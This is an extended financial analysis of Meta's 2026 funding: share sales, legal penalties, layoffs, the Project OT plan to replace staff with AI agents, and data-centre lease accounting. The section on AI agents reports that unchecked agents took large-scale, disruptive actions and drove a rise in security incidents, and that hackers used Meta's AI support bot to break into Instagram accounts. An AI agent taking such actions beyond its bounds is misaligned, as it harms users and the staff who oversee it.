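Meta (2026) announced the prices of both offerings on the day it launched them. Investors ordered about five times as many Class A shares as Meta was selling, as 杨 reports in *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购，超半数分配给长期投资者及现有股东*, citing Bloomberg. The shares were priced at $625, 2.7% below the last close before the announcement, and closed at $620 a day later.

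Three of Meta's chip suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, had reportedly shown interest in buying up to $5 billion of the shares between them. Meta would then spend some of that money on their chips. Their interest is weaker evidence of confidence in Meta than a pension fund's would be, because they gain from Meta's spending even if Meta's shareholders don't.

If Meta sold the full $97.5 billion at $625 a share, it would issue about 156 million shares, or 6% of its existing shares. Someone who owns 1% of Meta would then own about 0.94%. That is a modest dilution for most of a year's capex, as long as the capex earns something. Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised money the same way in June, selling $84.75 billion of shares.

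### Shares without votes

The $60 billion part depends on a new type of share. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), Meta will create non-voting Class C shares on 19 January 2027 and give shareholders one for every share they already own. This works like a two-for-one split, so someone with one share worth $620 would have two worth roughly $310 each, only one of them with a vote.

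Meta can then sell more Class C shares, or use them to pay employees and buy companies, without changing who controls it. Zuckerberg's holding companies could approve the change alone because they had 56.1% of the votes in October, thanks to Class B shares that carry ten votes each.

Selling shares to raise money would not by itself have threatened Zuckerberg's control. The 40 million new Class A shares reduce his holding companies' share of the votes to about 55.7%, and selling another $60 billion of Class A shares at $625 each would reduce it to about 54.8%. Sales by Zuckerberg would matter more, because each Class B share loses its extra votes when it goes to an outsider. Meta warned in its filing that his voting power could fall to about 53% or lower if he sold a lot of shares to pay higher taxes. A one-time 5% tax on billionaires was on California's November ballot.

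Zuckerberg could sell Class C shares to pay such a tax and keep his votes. Almazora reports that a deal with the board lets him sell 20% of the Class C shares he receives, and that in return he promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. So AI spending is only one of the reasons for the new shares.

### Settlements and penalties

Meta also needs cash for its legal problems. In August it agreed to settle claims by American state attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health. It recorded a charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter, which was the main reason operating profit fell by 37% to $13 billion.

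That charge is a poor measure of the cash Meta needs this year. Gerut reports that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, depending on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. Spread evenly, this would be $1.8 billion a year, less than 2% of the cash that Meta's operations brought in during 2025. The settlement therefore does little to explain the negative free cash flow in the third quarter, when cash from operations rose slightly and capex rose by more.

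A penalty in New Mexico could cost Meta much more. On 21 October, hours before Meta reported its results, a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal, so it may pay much later, or much less, or nothing. Paying the full amount at once would take 30% of its cash and securities and offset all the proceeds of the Class A share sale.

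Meta recorded $2.4 billion of other legal charges in the second quarter, and it faces several more trials over young users in the coming months. Legal costs affect whether Meta can afford its data centres, since the same cash pays for both.

### Is the spending paying off?

Investors have argued about this for at least a year. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell after the company said that its expenses would grow faster in 2026. In *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025), Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, called the spending "absolutely massive" but argued that revenue growth of 26% showed that AI was working in Meta's advertising products.

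A year later revenue had grown another 26%. In the third quarter of 2026 Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). That fits with AI making the ads work better, although a stronger economy may again explain part of the increase. Zuckerberg said Meta's investments "are paying off", and the shares rose more than 5% that evening.

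However, Meta is turning much less of its new revenue into profit. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was $40.6 billion higher than a year earlier but operating profit was $3.9 billion lower, based on third-quarter figures from Meta (2026) and its earlier releases. Without the $12.3 billion of legal charges in the second and third quarters, operating profit would have been about $8.4 billion higher than a year earlier. That is roughly 20 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, compared with the 41 cents of operating profit Meta made on the average dollar in 2025.

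In July, Meta still expected its 2026 operating profit to beat the $83.3 billion it made in 2025. It would now need about $28.6 billion in operating profit in the fourth quarter to do that. Meta expects revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion that quarter, so it would have to keep 38 or 39 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit. It kept 35 cents in the third quarter, not counting the settlement.

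Meta's advertising growth in 2026 also doesn't show that the next $140 billion of capex will produce similar gains. The servers that improved ads that year were mostly ones Meta had bought in 2025 or earlier, when it was spending half as much. The easiest improvements may come first, and a growing share of the money may go to products other than advertising.

Li said in October that Meta's AI businesses should start to add revenue in 2027. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair expect investors to keep questioning the financing and the potential for more share sales. Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

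Meta needs a large but not unrealistic amount of extra revenue. In the example above, one year's capex added $20 billion a year of depreciation. Electricity, maintenance and staff might bring the total to $30 billion. Meta's revenue grew by $36.5 billion in 2025, so one more year of similar growth would cover it, if the growth came from the new computing power and cost little else to produce. But Meta plans to keep spending, and another $140 billion in 2027 would require a further $30 billion of revenue a year.

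The advertising results are good evidence that Meta's earlier spending was worthwhile, and they make it unlikely that the company is in financial danger. They are much weaker evidence that Meta was right to double its spending. Investors can't judge that until the new data centres have been running for a while, by which time Meta will have spent the money.

### What Meta has said about 2027

Meta declined in October to give a capex figure for 2027. According to Yicai's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026), it expects to keep investing heavily in its core business and in new AI projects. It also expects strong full-year revenue growth in 2027 from new AI products and from AI's contribution to advertising.

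Otto forecasts that the technology industry will spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, a rise of about 52%. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate from $140 billion, it would reach about $213 billion. Unless its operations brought in far more than the $116 billion they did in 2025, Meta would need most of the money from the share sales, or a lot more debt, to pay for that.

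Meta's existing contracts also limit how far it could cut back. Reuters reports that the company has committed to spend about $825 billion, mainly on data centres, other AI infrastructure and cloud computing. That is seven times the cash its operations brought in during 2025. The payments will be spread over many years and not all will count as capex, but Meta will owe much of this money even if Muse never makes a profit.

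## The 8,000 job cuts and how much they could fund

On 23 April 2026, Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told employees in a memo that the company would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, on 20 May. Meta would also leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. Gale wrote that the cuts would make the company more efficient and help to "offset the other investments we're making". *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Bloomberg published the memo and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that it was accurate.

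Six days later Meta raised its capex range. The layoffs can pay for only a small part of its data centres, although the timing suggested that one was funding the other. On reasonable assumptions, the 8,000 jobs cost Meta about $3.2 billion a year, which would cover eight days of capex at $145 billion a year.

### A second round that Meta called off

In March, Reuters reported that Meta was considering much bigger layoffs, of 20% of its workforce. A Meta spokesperson called this "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By then, though, Meta's executives had been planning large cuts for about two months.

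The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), published in August, describes a plan called Project OT, for "Organisation Transformation". Zuckerberg and his top executives drew it up in January at his compound in Hawaii. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would oversee the agents. Job cuts would come in two waves, in May and November. One human-resources executive expected them to be at least as big as the cuts of around 25% three years earlier.

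A quarter of Meta's staff in early 2026 was about 19,500 people, so if the executive's projection was right, the November wave could have removed another 11,500 or so.

Executives also considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the figure but said it came from scenarios for certain teams and that the exercise excluded several major units. Klaric's claim in *The Pulse* (2026) that Meta's leaders had decided on these cuts goes further than the evidence.

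On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for further cuts in November. A day earlier, Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) had mentioned further deep cuts later in the year. Reuters could not find out why he changed his mind. Possible reasons include the employee revolt, disappointing internal data on the agents, and some investors' questions about what Meta had to show for its AI spending.

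In June, Zuckerberg told employees that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. The second wave therefore did not go ahead as planned, but he did not rule out cuts to individual teams or another large round in 2027.

The May layoffs went ahead on schedule. Employees in Singapore began receiving emails at 4 a.m. local time on 20 May, according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Meta moved another 7,000 people to new AI projects the same week, so in total nearly a fifth of the company lost or changed jobs.

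Meta had already made smaller cuts. *Meta Cuts Several Hundred Jobs, Forecasts $162B-$169B 2026 Expenses on AI Buildout* lists Reality Labs, social media, recruiting and sales among the areas affected. Ruwitch mentions about 700 layoffs in April connected with Reality Labs.

### Why the headcount barely fell at first

| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 71,970 |
| End of 2022 | 86,482 |
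| End of 2023 | 67,317 |
| End of 2024 | 74,067 |
| End of 2025 | 78,865 |
| 31 March 2026 | 77,986 |
| 30 June 2026 | 75,472 |

The year-end figures come from Stock Analysis' *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)* (2026) and the two later ones from Meta. Headcount fell by only 2,514 between March and June because the June figure still includes about 8,000 people who were being laid off. American law generally requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so an employee who gets notice on 20 May can stay on the payroll until late July.

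The fall of 2,514 was therefore almost entirely in addition to the layoffs. Some of it probably reflects the Reality Labs cuts in April. The rest is likely people who left for ordinary reasons and whom Meta didn't replace, which fits its decision to leave 6,000 roles open.

Excluding the 8,000 people whose jobs were cut, Meta had about 67,500 employees in June, 13% fewer than in March. Meta expected most of the 8,000 to be out of its headcount by the end of September. If new hires matched other departures over the summer, the September headcount would be between 67,500 and 71,500, depending on how many of the 8,000 it still included.

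### What the cuts cost and what they save

Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance in the second quarter, or about $147,500 for each of the 8,000 people. It did not estimate the saving in its July results, so outsiders have to estimate it from what a job costs.

A cost of $300,000 to $500,000 per job seems reasonable as a rough estimate from Meta's accounts, though it is still an assumption. In the first half of 2025, before Meta hired most of its very expensive AI researchers, it recorded $9 billion of pay in shares. Spread across about 75,000 employees, that is an annual rate of roughly $240,000 per person, before salaries, bonuses and health insurance. But highly paid engineers pull up the average, and the people who left may have earned less.

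| Assumed yearly cost per job | Saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of $145 billion capex | Share of $169 billion expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed cost per job. At $600,000 per job, the saving would still be only 3.3% of capex. Even the 25% cut that the human-resources executive projected would have saved about $7.8 billion at $400,000 per job, or 5% of capex. Dismissing every employee Meta had in March would have saved about $31 billion, a little more than a fifth of the $145 billion.

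Very little of the net saving would come in 2026. If pay stopped around 20 July, Meta would save between $1.1 billion and $1.8 billion by the end of December. After $1.18 billion of severance, the net result for the year would be between a loss of $0.1 billion and a gain of $0.6 billion.

This helps explain why Meta left its forecast for total 2026 expenses at $162 billion to $169 billion in April, less than a week after announcing the layoffs. A gain of a few hundred million dollars would hardly show in a range $7 billion wide. Meta may also have allowed for the cuts in its January forecast, since its executives were already working on Project OT. In July Meta raised the bottom of the range to $165 billion to account for legal charges and didn't mention any saving from the layoffs.

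The cuts also haven't stopped costs from growing. Meta reported costs of $51.6 billion for the third quarter. Excluding the settlement with the state attorneys general, they were about $41.7 billion, still $11 billion more than a year earlier. At $400,000 per job per year, the layoffs save $0.8 billion per quarter.

The job cuts also save Meta less in cash, which it needs to buy servers, than in expenses, because some pay is in shares. If shares make up half of the $400,000 expense of a job, cutting that job saves only about $200,000 a year in cash. Meta also issues fewer shares, which benefits existing shareholders but doesn't fund servers. Across 8,000 jobs, the cash saving is $1.6 billion a year, or 1.1% of $145 billion. The actual saving would be somewhat higher because Meta would also pay less tax on its employees' behalf.

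### Offsetting the data centres

Comparing the saving with capex makes Gale's explanation look a little weaker than it is, because Meta buys a server once but saves the cost of a job every year. In the earlier example, $140 billion of capex added $20 billion a year to depreciation. A saving of $3.2 billion a year would offset 16% of that increase. If Meta would otherwise have filled the 6,000 open roles at the same cost per job, the job cuts and unfilled roles together would save $5.6 billion a year and offset 28%.

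The cuts could also help Meta borrow. The $1.6 billion of cash from the layoffs would cover the estimated $1.2 billion a year of interest on its second-quarter borrowing, though Meta would still have to repay the principal.

It is fair to say that the layoffs "offset" Meta's other investments, but not that they "pay for" them. Gale also may not have been thinking mainly of buildings and chips, since the "other investments" could include the pay of AI researchers, which has risen a lot.

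Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) ties the cuts to heavy spending on AI in general, including talent and infrastructure. Neither Gale's memo nor the news coverage of it links the cuts to Jamnagar. The memo came seven weeks before the Indian deal, and Meta probably won't start paying rent there until about 2028.

A lease of that size wouldn't require mass layoffs anyway. At the hypothetical rent of $100 per kilowatt per month used earlier, 168 MW would cost about $200 million a year, excluding servers. That is about the same as the cost of 500 jobs at $400,000 each.

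### Replacing people with AI agents

Project OT is direct evidence that Meta's leaders wanted AI to do the work of many employees. Meta described the project to Reuters as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work such as producing training data. This is compatible with the reported plan to use AI agents, since replacing people with software is one way to cut costs.

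An internal post called the AI-Native Playbook set out the new structure, according to The Next Web. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become "pods" of three to five people. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and Meta would remove layers of middle management. At least 11 units had introduced pods by June.

Pods don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Replacing a team of ten with one pod of four cuts 60% of the jobs, while splitting the team into two pods of five cuts none. The number of jobs Meta can remove depends on how much work the agents can do.

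The results were mixed by that measure. In June Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, posted that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen only 36%. The Next Web concludes that the agents were "producing volume rather than value".

That seems a bit harsh. Meta had 1% fewer employees in June than a year earlier, so 36% more features would be an impressive gain if the features were as useful as before and AI caused the increase. Some of the internal changes could also bring benefits later. But 36% is well short of what Meta would need to shrink a team by 60% without losing output. For four people to do the work of ten, each would have to produce two and a half times as much.

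The agents also caused damage. Major technical and security incidents, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40% from the previous year, and the time employees spent on them rose 70%. An internal post in April blamed unchecked agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In June, hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant page of the Obama White House. Meta declined to comment on the internal data.

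Agents had therefore probably not taken over the work of the 8,000 people by May. Meta seems to have cut jobs partly because it expected agents to improve quickly. The 7,000 transfers support this, because Meta put many of those people to work producing data to train AI models. However, these results are from the first half of 2026, and Meta has since released a stronger model, so they are weak evidence of what its agents can do now.

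### Recording employees at work

Meta had required US staff to have software on their devices that recorded keystrokes and mouse clicks, and many employees believed they were training their own replacements.

Recordings like these are useful for training an agent to operate a computer because they capture the small steps people take without thinking, most of which a written manual would leave out. When an employee files an expense claim, for example, the software can record that they clicked the "amount" box, typed 42.50 and pressed "submit". If the training data also includes what was on the screen at each step, a model can learn to predict the next action from the current screen. After enough examples from different people, it can try to fill in a claim that wasn't in the training data.

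More than 1,000 employees signed a petition against the programme, and some put up flyers for the petition on office walls. Mack Ward, a software engineer, wrote a post urging colleagues to sign it, which more than 2,000 people liked. Ward compared AI to a freight train but argued that it wasn't too late to slow down and consider how society wanted to use it.

The thousand people who signed the petition were little more than 1% of Meta's staff, but signing it just before a mass layoff took some courage. Meta's own survey is better evidence of how widespread the unhappiness was. The share of favourable answers fell from 74% to 55% in half a year, according to The Next Web. The layoffs, the transfers and the tracking all happened in that period, so the survey can't show which of them upset people most.

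Some employees also objected to being transferred to a team of about 2,000 people that Maher Saba, a vice president of engineering, was building to make AI tools with the tracking data. They called the recruitment a "draft" because they could not refuse. Meta said people who joined would be safe from the layoffs. Each manager would oversee about 50 of them. Elsewhere in the company, Meta had engineers write software puzzles as training data, and many of them described this in internal posts as rote work.

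In a question-and-answer session a week before the layoffs, Bosworth acknowledged that many employees were anxious about their futures. "It's all bad," he told them, according to a recording quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Meta paused the tracking in June. Twenty-six employees have also sued over the layoffs, alleging that Meta's AI systems targeted people on medical leave. Meta has said that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions, but that doesn't directly address how it chose whom to lay off.

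The employees' fears were at least partly justified, since the planning documents show that executives wanted agents to take over much of the employees' work. It is much less certain that the tracking data would have made that possible.

### Fewer employees, more expensive ones

Meta might also have cut jobs because it had hired too many people. That was a plausible reason for the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, when it cut more than 11,000 jobs and then another 10,000. Its headcount had grown by 23% in 2021 and 20% in 2022.

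Overhiring is a weaker explanation for the 2026 cuts. Headcount grew by only 6% in 2025, while revenue grew by about 22%. The cuts would return Meta to almost exactly the headcount it had at the end of 2023, when it was a much smaller business. Some teams may still have had too many people, but the totals don't suggest that Meta as a whole did.

There is much better evidence that Meta is moving money from ordinary staff to AI specialists. In October 2025 Li named pay as the second-largest source of expense growth for 2026, after infrastructure, and singled out AI talent. HR Dive (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers within months and that some of its offers reached $100 million. If Meta spread a $100 million offer over four years, that hire would cost as much each year as about 60 employees at $400,000 each.

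Meta's accounts are consistent with this. In the first half of 2026 it recorded $13.7 billion of share-based pay, up 52% from a year earlier, with roughly the same number of employees. That $4.7 billion increase is more than cutting the 8,000 jobs would save in a full year, even at $500,000 per job.

Meta doesn't publish how much of the increase went to AI specialists, and some of it could be bigger awards to other employees it wanted to keep. Still, a company trying only to cut workforce spending would not have let this cost grow so fast.

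### Reassuring investors

Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) presents the cuts as a way to protect profit margins and reassure investors. Analysts expected Meta's free cash flow to fall by 83% in 2026, and companies often use layoffs to show that they can control costs.

Investors would notice the saving more in Meta's profit than in its capex. A saving of $3.2 billion a year is about 4% of Meta's 2025 operating profit. It would raise the operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) by a little more than one percentage point, based on 2026 revenue of roughly $256 billion.

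Other companies were also cutting jobs. Axios lists about 16,000 cuts at Amazon, 4,000 at the payments company Block (half its staff), and around 1,000 each at Salesforce and Snap. Microsoft offered buyouts to 7% of its employees on the day of Gale's memo. This fits the idea that investors were rewarding cuts, but it would also fit if these companies had all found that AI tools let them manage with fewer people, or were copying each other.

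The timing also suggests a link between the layoffs and the spending, since news of the cuts came just before Meta told investors that it would spend up to $10 billion more. But Gale wrote that announcing the layoffs early was the best option "given the circumstances". Reports of large cuts had circulated since March, so Meta may have chosen the date to end the rumours rather than to prepare investors for its results.

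Investors were probably one of several reasons for the job cuts, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. By contrast, Meta's own documents show the plan to use AI agents, and its accounts show the rise in pay.

### What Zuckerberg told employees afterwards

Zuckerberg admitted in June that Meta had made "mistakes" in reorganising its workforce around AI. He promised as much stability as possible but said that the world was "changing in ways that are out of our control" and that Meta would almost certainly make more mistakes, according to Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). Managers were trying to find new roles for the people they had reassigned to train AI models.

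At a meeting with employees in July, he gave a more specific explanation, saying that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. He still expected benefits within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027. In August Bosworth told employees to stop asking for extra time off on the grounds that AI had made them more productive.

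Zuckerberg's account suggests that Meta's idea was premature rather than wrong. In a 6,500-word essay published over the summer, he predicted that AI would create plenty of jobs across the economy but that individual companies might employ fewer people. Meta has also been running advertisements that say it is betting on people. Its employees have good reason to pay more attention to the essay than to the advertisements, because Zuckerberg's promise of no more company-wide layoffs expires at the end of December.

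## How leasing adds capacity and where its cost appears

Reliance is paying for the building in Jamnagar, so Meta gets a new data centre without funding its construction upfront. Meta pays for the building through rent instead, so the cost comes later and appears in a different part of its accounts. Leasing is one of several ways Meta adds computing power, and these differ in who loses money if a data centre ends up empty.

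### Four ways to get computing power

| Method | Who pays first | Who owns it | Who loses if Meta doesn't need it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building its own site | Meta | Meta | Meta | About two years from the start of construction |
| Leasing a building | The landlord for the building, usually Meta for the servers | The landlord owns the building, usually Meta the servers | Meta until the lease ends, then the landlord | About two years for a new building, less for a finished one |
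| Joint venture | Mostly outside investors, with Meta paying a smaller share | The venture owns the building, Meta the servers | Meta during the lease and through any guarantee, then mostly the investors | About two years or more |
| Renting from a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | Meta until the contract ends, then the cloud company | Fastest, since some capacity is ready to use |

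Meta broke ground in February 2026 on a 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana. The campus will cost more than $10 billion and should open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026). Meta has to pay nearly all of that cost before it can use the site, but it doesn't pay a landlord's profit and can change the building as it likes.

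Leasing lets Meta have more data centres under construction at once, because Reliance brings its own land, power, builders and money. It doesn't necessarily get a new one finished sooner, since the Jamnagar data centre should take about as long to build as the one in Lebanon, Indiana.

In a joint venture, Meta and an investment firm own a company that builds the data centre and rents it to Meta. For the El Paso campus, Meta agreed to pay 20% of about $14 billion in development costs, with funds managed by BlackRock paying the other 80% (Meta, 2026). Meta contributed land and unfinished construction worth $2.3 billion, the funds contributed $4.9 billion in cash, and Meta then withdrew about $1 billion. That left Meta with $1.3 billion of the $6.2 billion in the venture, close to its 20% share.

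A venture can also reduce Meta's reported capex before the sale is complete. When Meta decides to hand over a site, it classifies it as "held for sale" and puts further payments for it on a separate line of its cash flow statement. Meta paid $674 million for such assets in the first half of 2026, none of which counted towards capex. Its later contributions to a venture don't count either, because they are investments in another company.

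Cloud contracts are the fastest option. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Susan Li said cloud companies already had capacity ready, while Meta's own sites took longer but gave it more efficiency and control. A cloud company buys the chips as well as the building, and its price has to cover both, plus electricity, interest and a profit.

Meta usually can't cancel these contracts, so it pays even if the servers sit idle. Under one less strict contract, Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but less if the provider sells some of it to other customers. Meta is acting as a buyer of last resort, which probably makes it easier for the provider to borrow and build.

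Meta uses these methods for different periods. On the main July call, Meta said it wanted as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027 and was confident it could use it. For 2028 and later, it plans to prepare buildings and networks but decide on servers nearer the time. This is sensible because, if demand is weak in 2028, leaving part of a building empty would be cheaper than filling it with servers Meta doesn't need.

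The Jamnagar data centre is due around mid-2028, so it won't help with the shortage of computing power that Meta described in July.

### How a lease enters the accounts

Suppose Meta signs a ten-year lease in 2026 for a building that opens in 2028, at a rent of $100 million a year.

1. **When Meta signs:** Meta owes $1 billion of future rent, but records no liability on its balance sheet and no capex. It includes the $1 billion in the notes to its accounts, in a total for leases that have not yet begun.
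2. **When Meta gets the use of the building:** Meta adds the lease to its balance sheet. It records the present value of the rent, since a payment due in ten years is worth less than one due now. At 5% interest, with rent paid at the end of each year, that is about $772 million. Meta records a liability of that size and a matching asset, the right to use the building.
3. **When Meta pays the rent:** If this is an operating lease, Meta reports a $100 million expense each year and no capex. If it is a finance lease, Meta splits each payment into interest and principal, as on a mortgage. In the first year, about $39 million is interest and $61 million is principal, and the $61 million counts as capex.

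Meta counts principal payments on finance leases as capex because it wants the figure to reflect all the property and equipment it needs. These payments were $1.8 billion in the first half of 2026, less than 4% of capex. Meta spent the rest on buying property and equipment directly.

Servers that Meta buys for a leased building count in full as capex, as they would in a building it owned. Work that Meta pays for on the building, such as extra cooling or stronger floors, also counts as capex. These are called leasehold improvements, and Meta had $8.2 billion of them in March.

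Rent on an operating lease still reduces Meta's free cash flow, because it reduces operating cash flow. Buying the building for $800 million would reduce free cash flow by that amount during construction, while leasing it would reduce free cash flow by $100 million a year from 2028. Leasing therefore leaves Meta with higher free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 than buying would, and lower free cash flow afterwards.

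Meta can't simply choose the type of lease it prefers. Under American accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it is close to a purchase. Meta would have a finance lease if, for example:

- it would own the building at the end, or was reasonably certain to buy it
- the lease covered most of the building's remaining life, which many companies take to mean at least 75%
- the present value of the rent was nearly all of the building's value, often taken to mean at least 90%
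- the building was so specialised that the landlord would have no other use for it

### Leases that have not begun

Meta's lease liabilities have grown slowly compared with the leases it has signed. The operating-lease liabilities on its balance sheet rose from $25.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $28.7 billion in June 2026. By 30 September, it had signed another $355.7 billion of leases that had not begun, according to 金融界's report on its latest quarterly filing, *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026).

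| Date in 2026 | Leases not yet begun | Other contracts Meta can't cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion |
| 30 June | $279.0 billion | $349.3 billion |
| 30 September | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion |

The June figures come from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. The lease total was $58.1 billion a year before the latest filing, according to OpenCapital, and has since grown sixfold. Most of the third-quarter increase came from about $68 billion of data-centre leases that Meta signed in July.

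The leases cover data centres and energy infrastructure and begin between late 2026 and 2036. The other contracts include cloud computing, electricity for data centres and device manufacturing for Reality Labs, according to InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026). *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) describes most of these contracts as tied to AI infrastructure.

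The leases and contracts add up to $810.2 billion. The total of about $825 billion mentioned earlier also includes $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta might never have to buy.

Adding the $825 billion to Meta's capex forecasts would also count some spending twice, because some of the contracts are for servers and network equipment, which will become capex when Meta pays for them.

Meta must pay about $121.4 billion under the contracts in 2027. Three months earlier, the amount due that year was $81.7 billion. The new total is more than the $116 billion in cash that Meta's operations brought in during 2025. They will probably bring in more in 2027, but much of that cash already has a use.

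Other large technology companies are also leasing capacity. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the total for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion. Meta accounts for roughly 27% of that, while the other four all have cloud customers who can help pay the rent.

If Meta signed a binding lease in June, its $355.7 billion total probably includes Jamnagar. At the hypothetical rent of about $200 million a year used earlier, a 15-year lease would cost $3 billion, less than 1% of that total.

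### What Reliance pays for and what Meta pays for

The cost of the El Paso data centre gives a rough estimate of how much spending the Jamnagar lease moves from Meta to Reliance. The buildings, power equipment, cooling and network connections at El Paso cost about $14 billion for 1 GW, or $14 million per megawatt. At that price, 168 MW would cost $2.35 billion. Construction workers earn much less in India, so the true cost could easily be closer to the $1.68 billion assumed earlier.

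Meta doesn't publish what it spends on servers per megawatt. As of March, it had paid $106 billion for the servers and network equipment it was using and $58.8 billion for its buildings, or about $1.80 on equipment for every dollar on buildings. At the same ratio, Jamnagar's servers and network equipment would cost about $25 million per megawatt.

| Estimate for Jamnagar | Per megawatt | For 168 MW | Who pays |
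|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | $14 million | $2.35 billion | Reliance |
| Servers and network equipment | $25 million | $4.2 billion | Probably Meta |
| Total | $39 million | $6.6 billion | |

On this estimate, Reliance pays for a little over a third of the site, and Meta would still have to spend $4.2 billion, assuming it buys the servers.

The server figure is probably too low because Meta keeps buildings in its accounts for decades but removes old servers when it replaces them. AI servers also cost far more than the ordinary ones in many of its older data centres. But some of Meta's servers are in leased buildings, which raises the ratio.

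Another way to estimate the cost is to count racks. Suppose a rack of AI chips draws 130 kilowatts and costs $4 million. A site with 168 MW for computing would hold about 1,290 racks, costing about $5.2 billion. If 168 MW is instead the whole site's power, less power would be left for servers and both estimates would fall by about a quarter.

Leasing the building is useful, but Meta would still bear most of the cost of an AI data centre because it would have to buy the servers. Filling the site once would take $4.2 billion of servers at today's price. If they last five years, Meta would have to fill the site three times during a 15-year lease, for a total of $12.7 billion. In a typical year, the servers would add about $850 million to Meta's depreciation, four times the hypothetical rent.

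### What could count as capex in 2026

Reliance's spending on construction does not count as Meta's capex. Meta's rent won't count as capex in 2026 either, even if the deal is a finance lease. If Meta paid some rent in advance, it would have less cash, but its capex usually wouldn't rise.

Meta could record some capex for Jamnagar in 2026 if it bought network equipment early or paid for design changes. It is much less likely to buy the servers two years early.

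The building may be an exception. When a landlord builds to a tenant's design, accounting rules can treat the tenant as the owner during construction if the tenant controls the unfinished building. Meta would then have to put the building on its balance sheet before it opened. This seems unlikely in Jamnagar, where Reliance is responsible for both design and construction.

Meta hasn't disclosed whether Jamnagar is an operating lease or a finance lease, and the answer could depend on small details. At 5% interest, the hypothetical rent of $200 million a year for 15 years has a present value of about $2.1 billion. If the building is worth $2.35 billion, that is 89% of its value, just below the usual 90% limit, so the lease could be an operating lease. If the rent were 5% higher, or the building slightly cheaper, it would be a finance lease.

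Whether Jamnagar is classed as a finance lease or an operating lease would make little difference to Meta's capex. A finance lease would add about $100 million of principal in its first year, less than 0.1% of what Meta is spending in 2026, while an operating lease would add nothing.

### Hyperion

Meta's best-known deal of this kind is for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in rural Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm (Meta, 2025). The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and they share development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportions. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash, while Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings and received about $3 billion back.

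The $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not servers, so any servers Meta buys for Hyperion will still appear in its accounts. The Next Web's *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture* describes Meta as keeping most of a $200 billion campus off its balance sheet, but the venture is much smaller than that.

Meta will rent the whole campus. According to Meta's filing for the first quarter of 2026, the leases begin in 2029 and commit it to about $12.3 billion over an initial four-year term. Meta can then renew them for up to 20 years in total. If all the leases started together, the rent would be about $3.1 billion a year.

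Four years of rent would repay less than half of the $27 billion, and few investors would risk Meta leaving then. Meta therefore also gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. The guarantee covers the first 16 years, and the agreed amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

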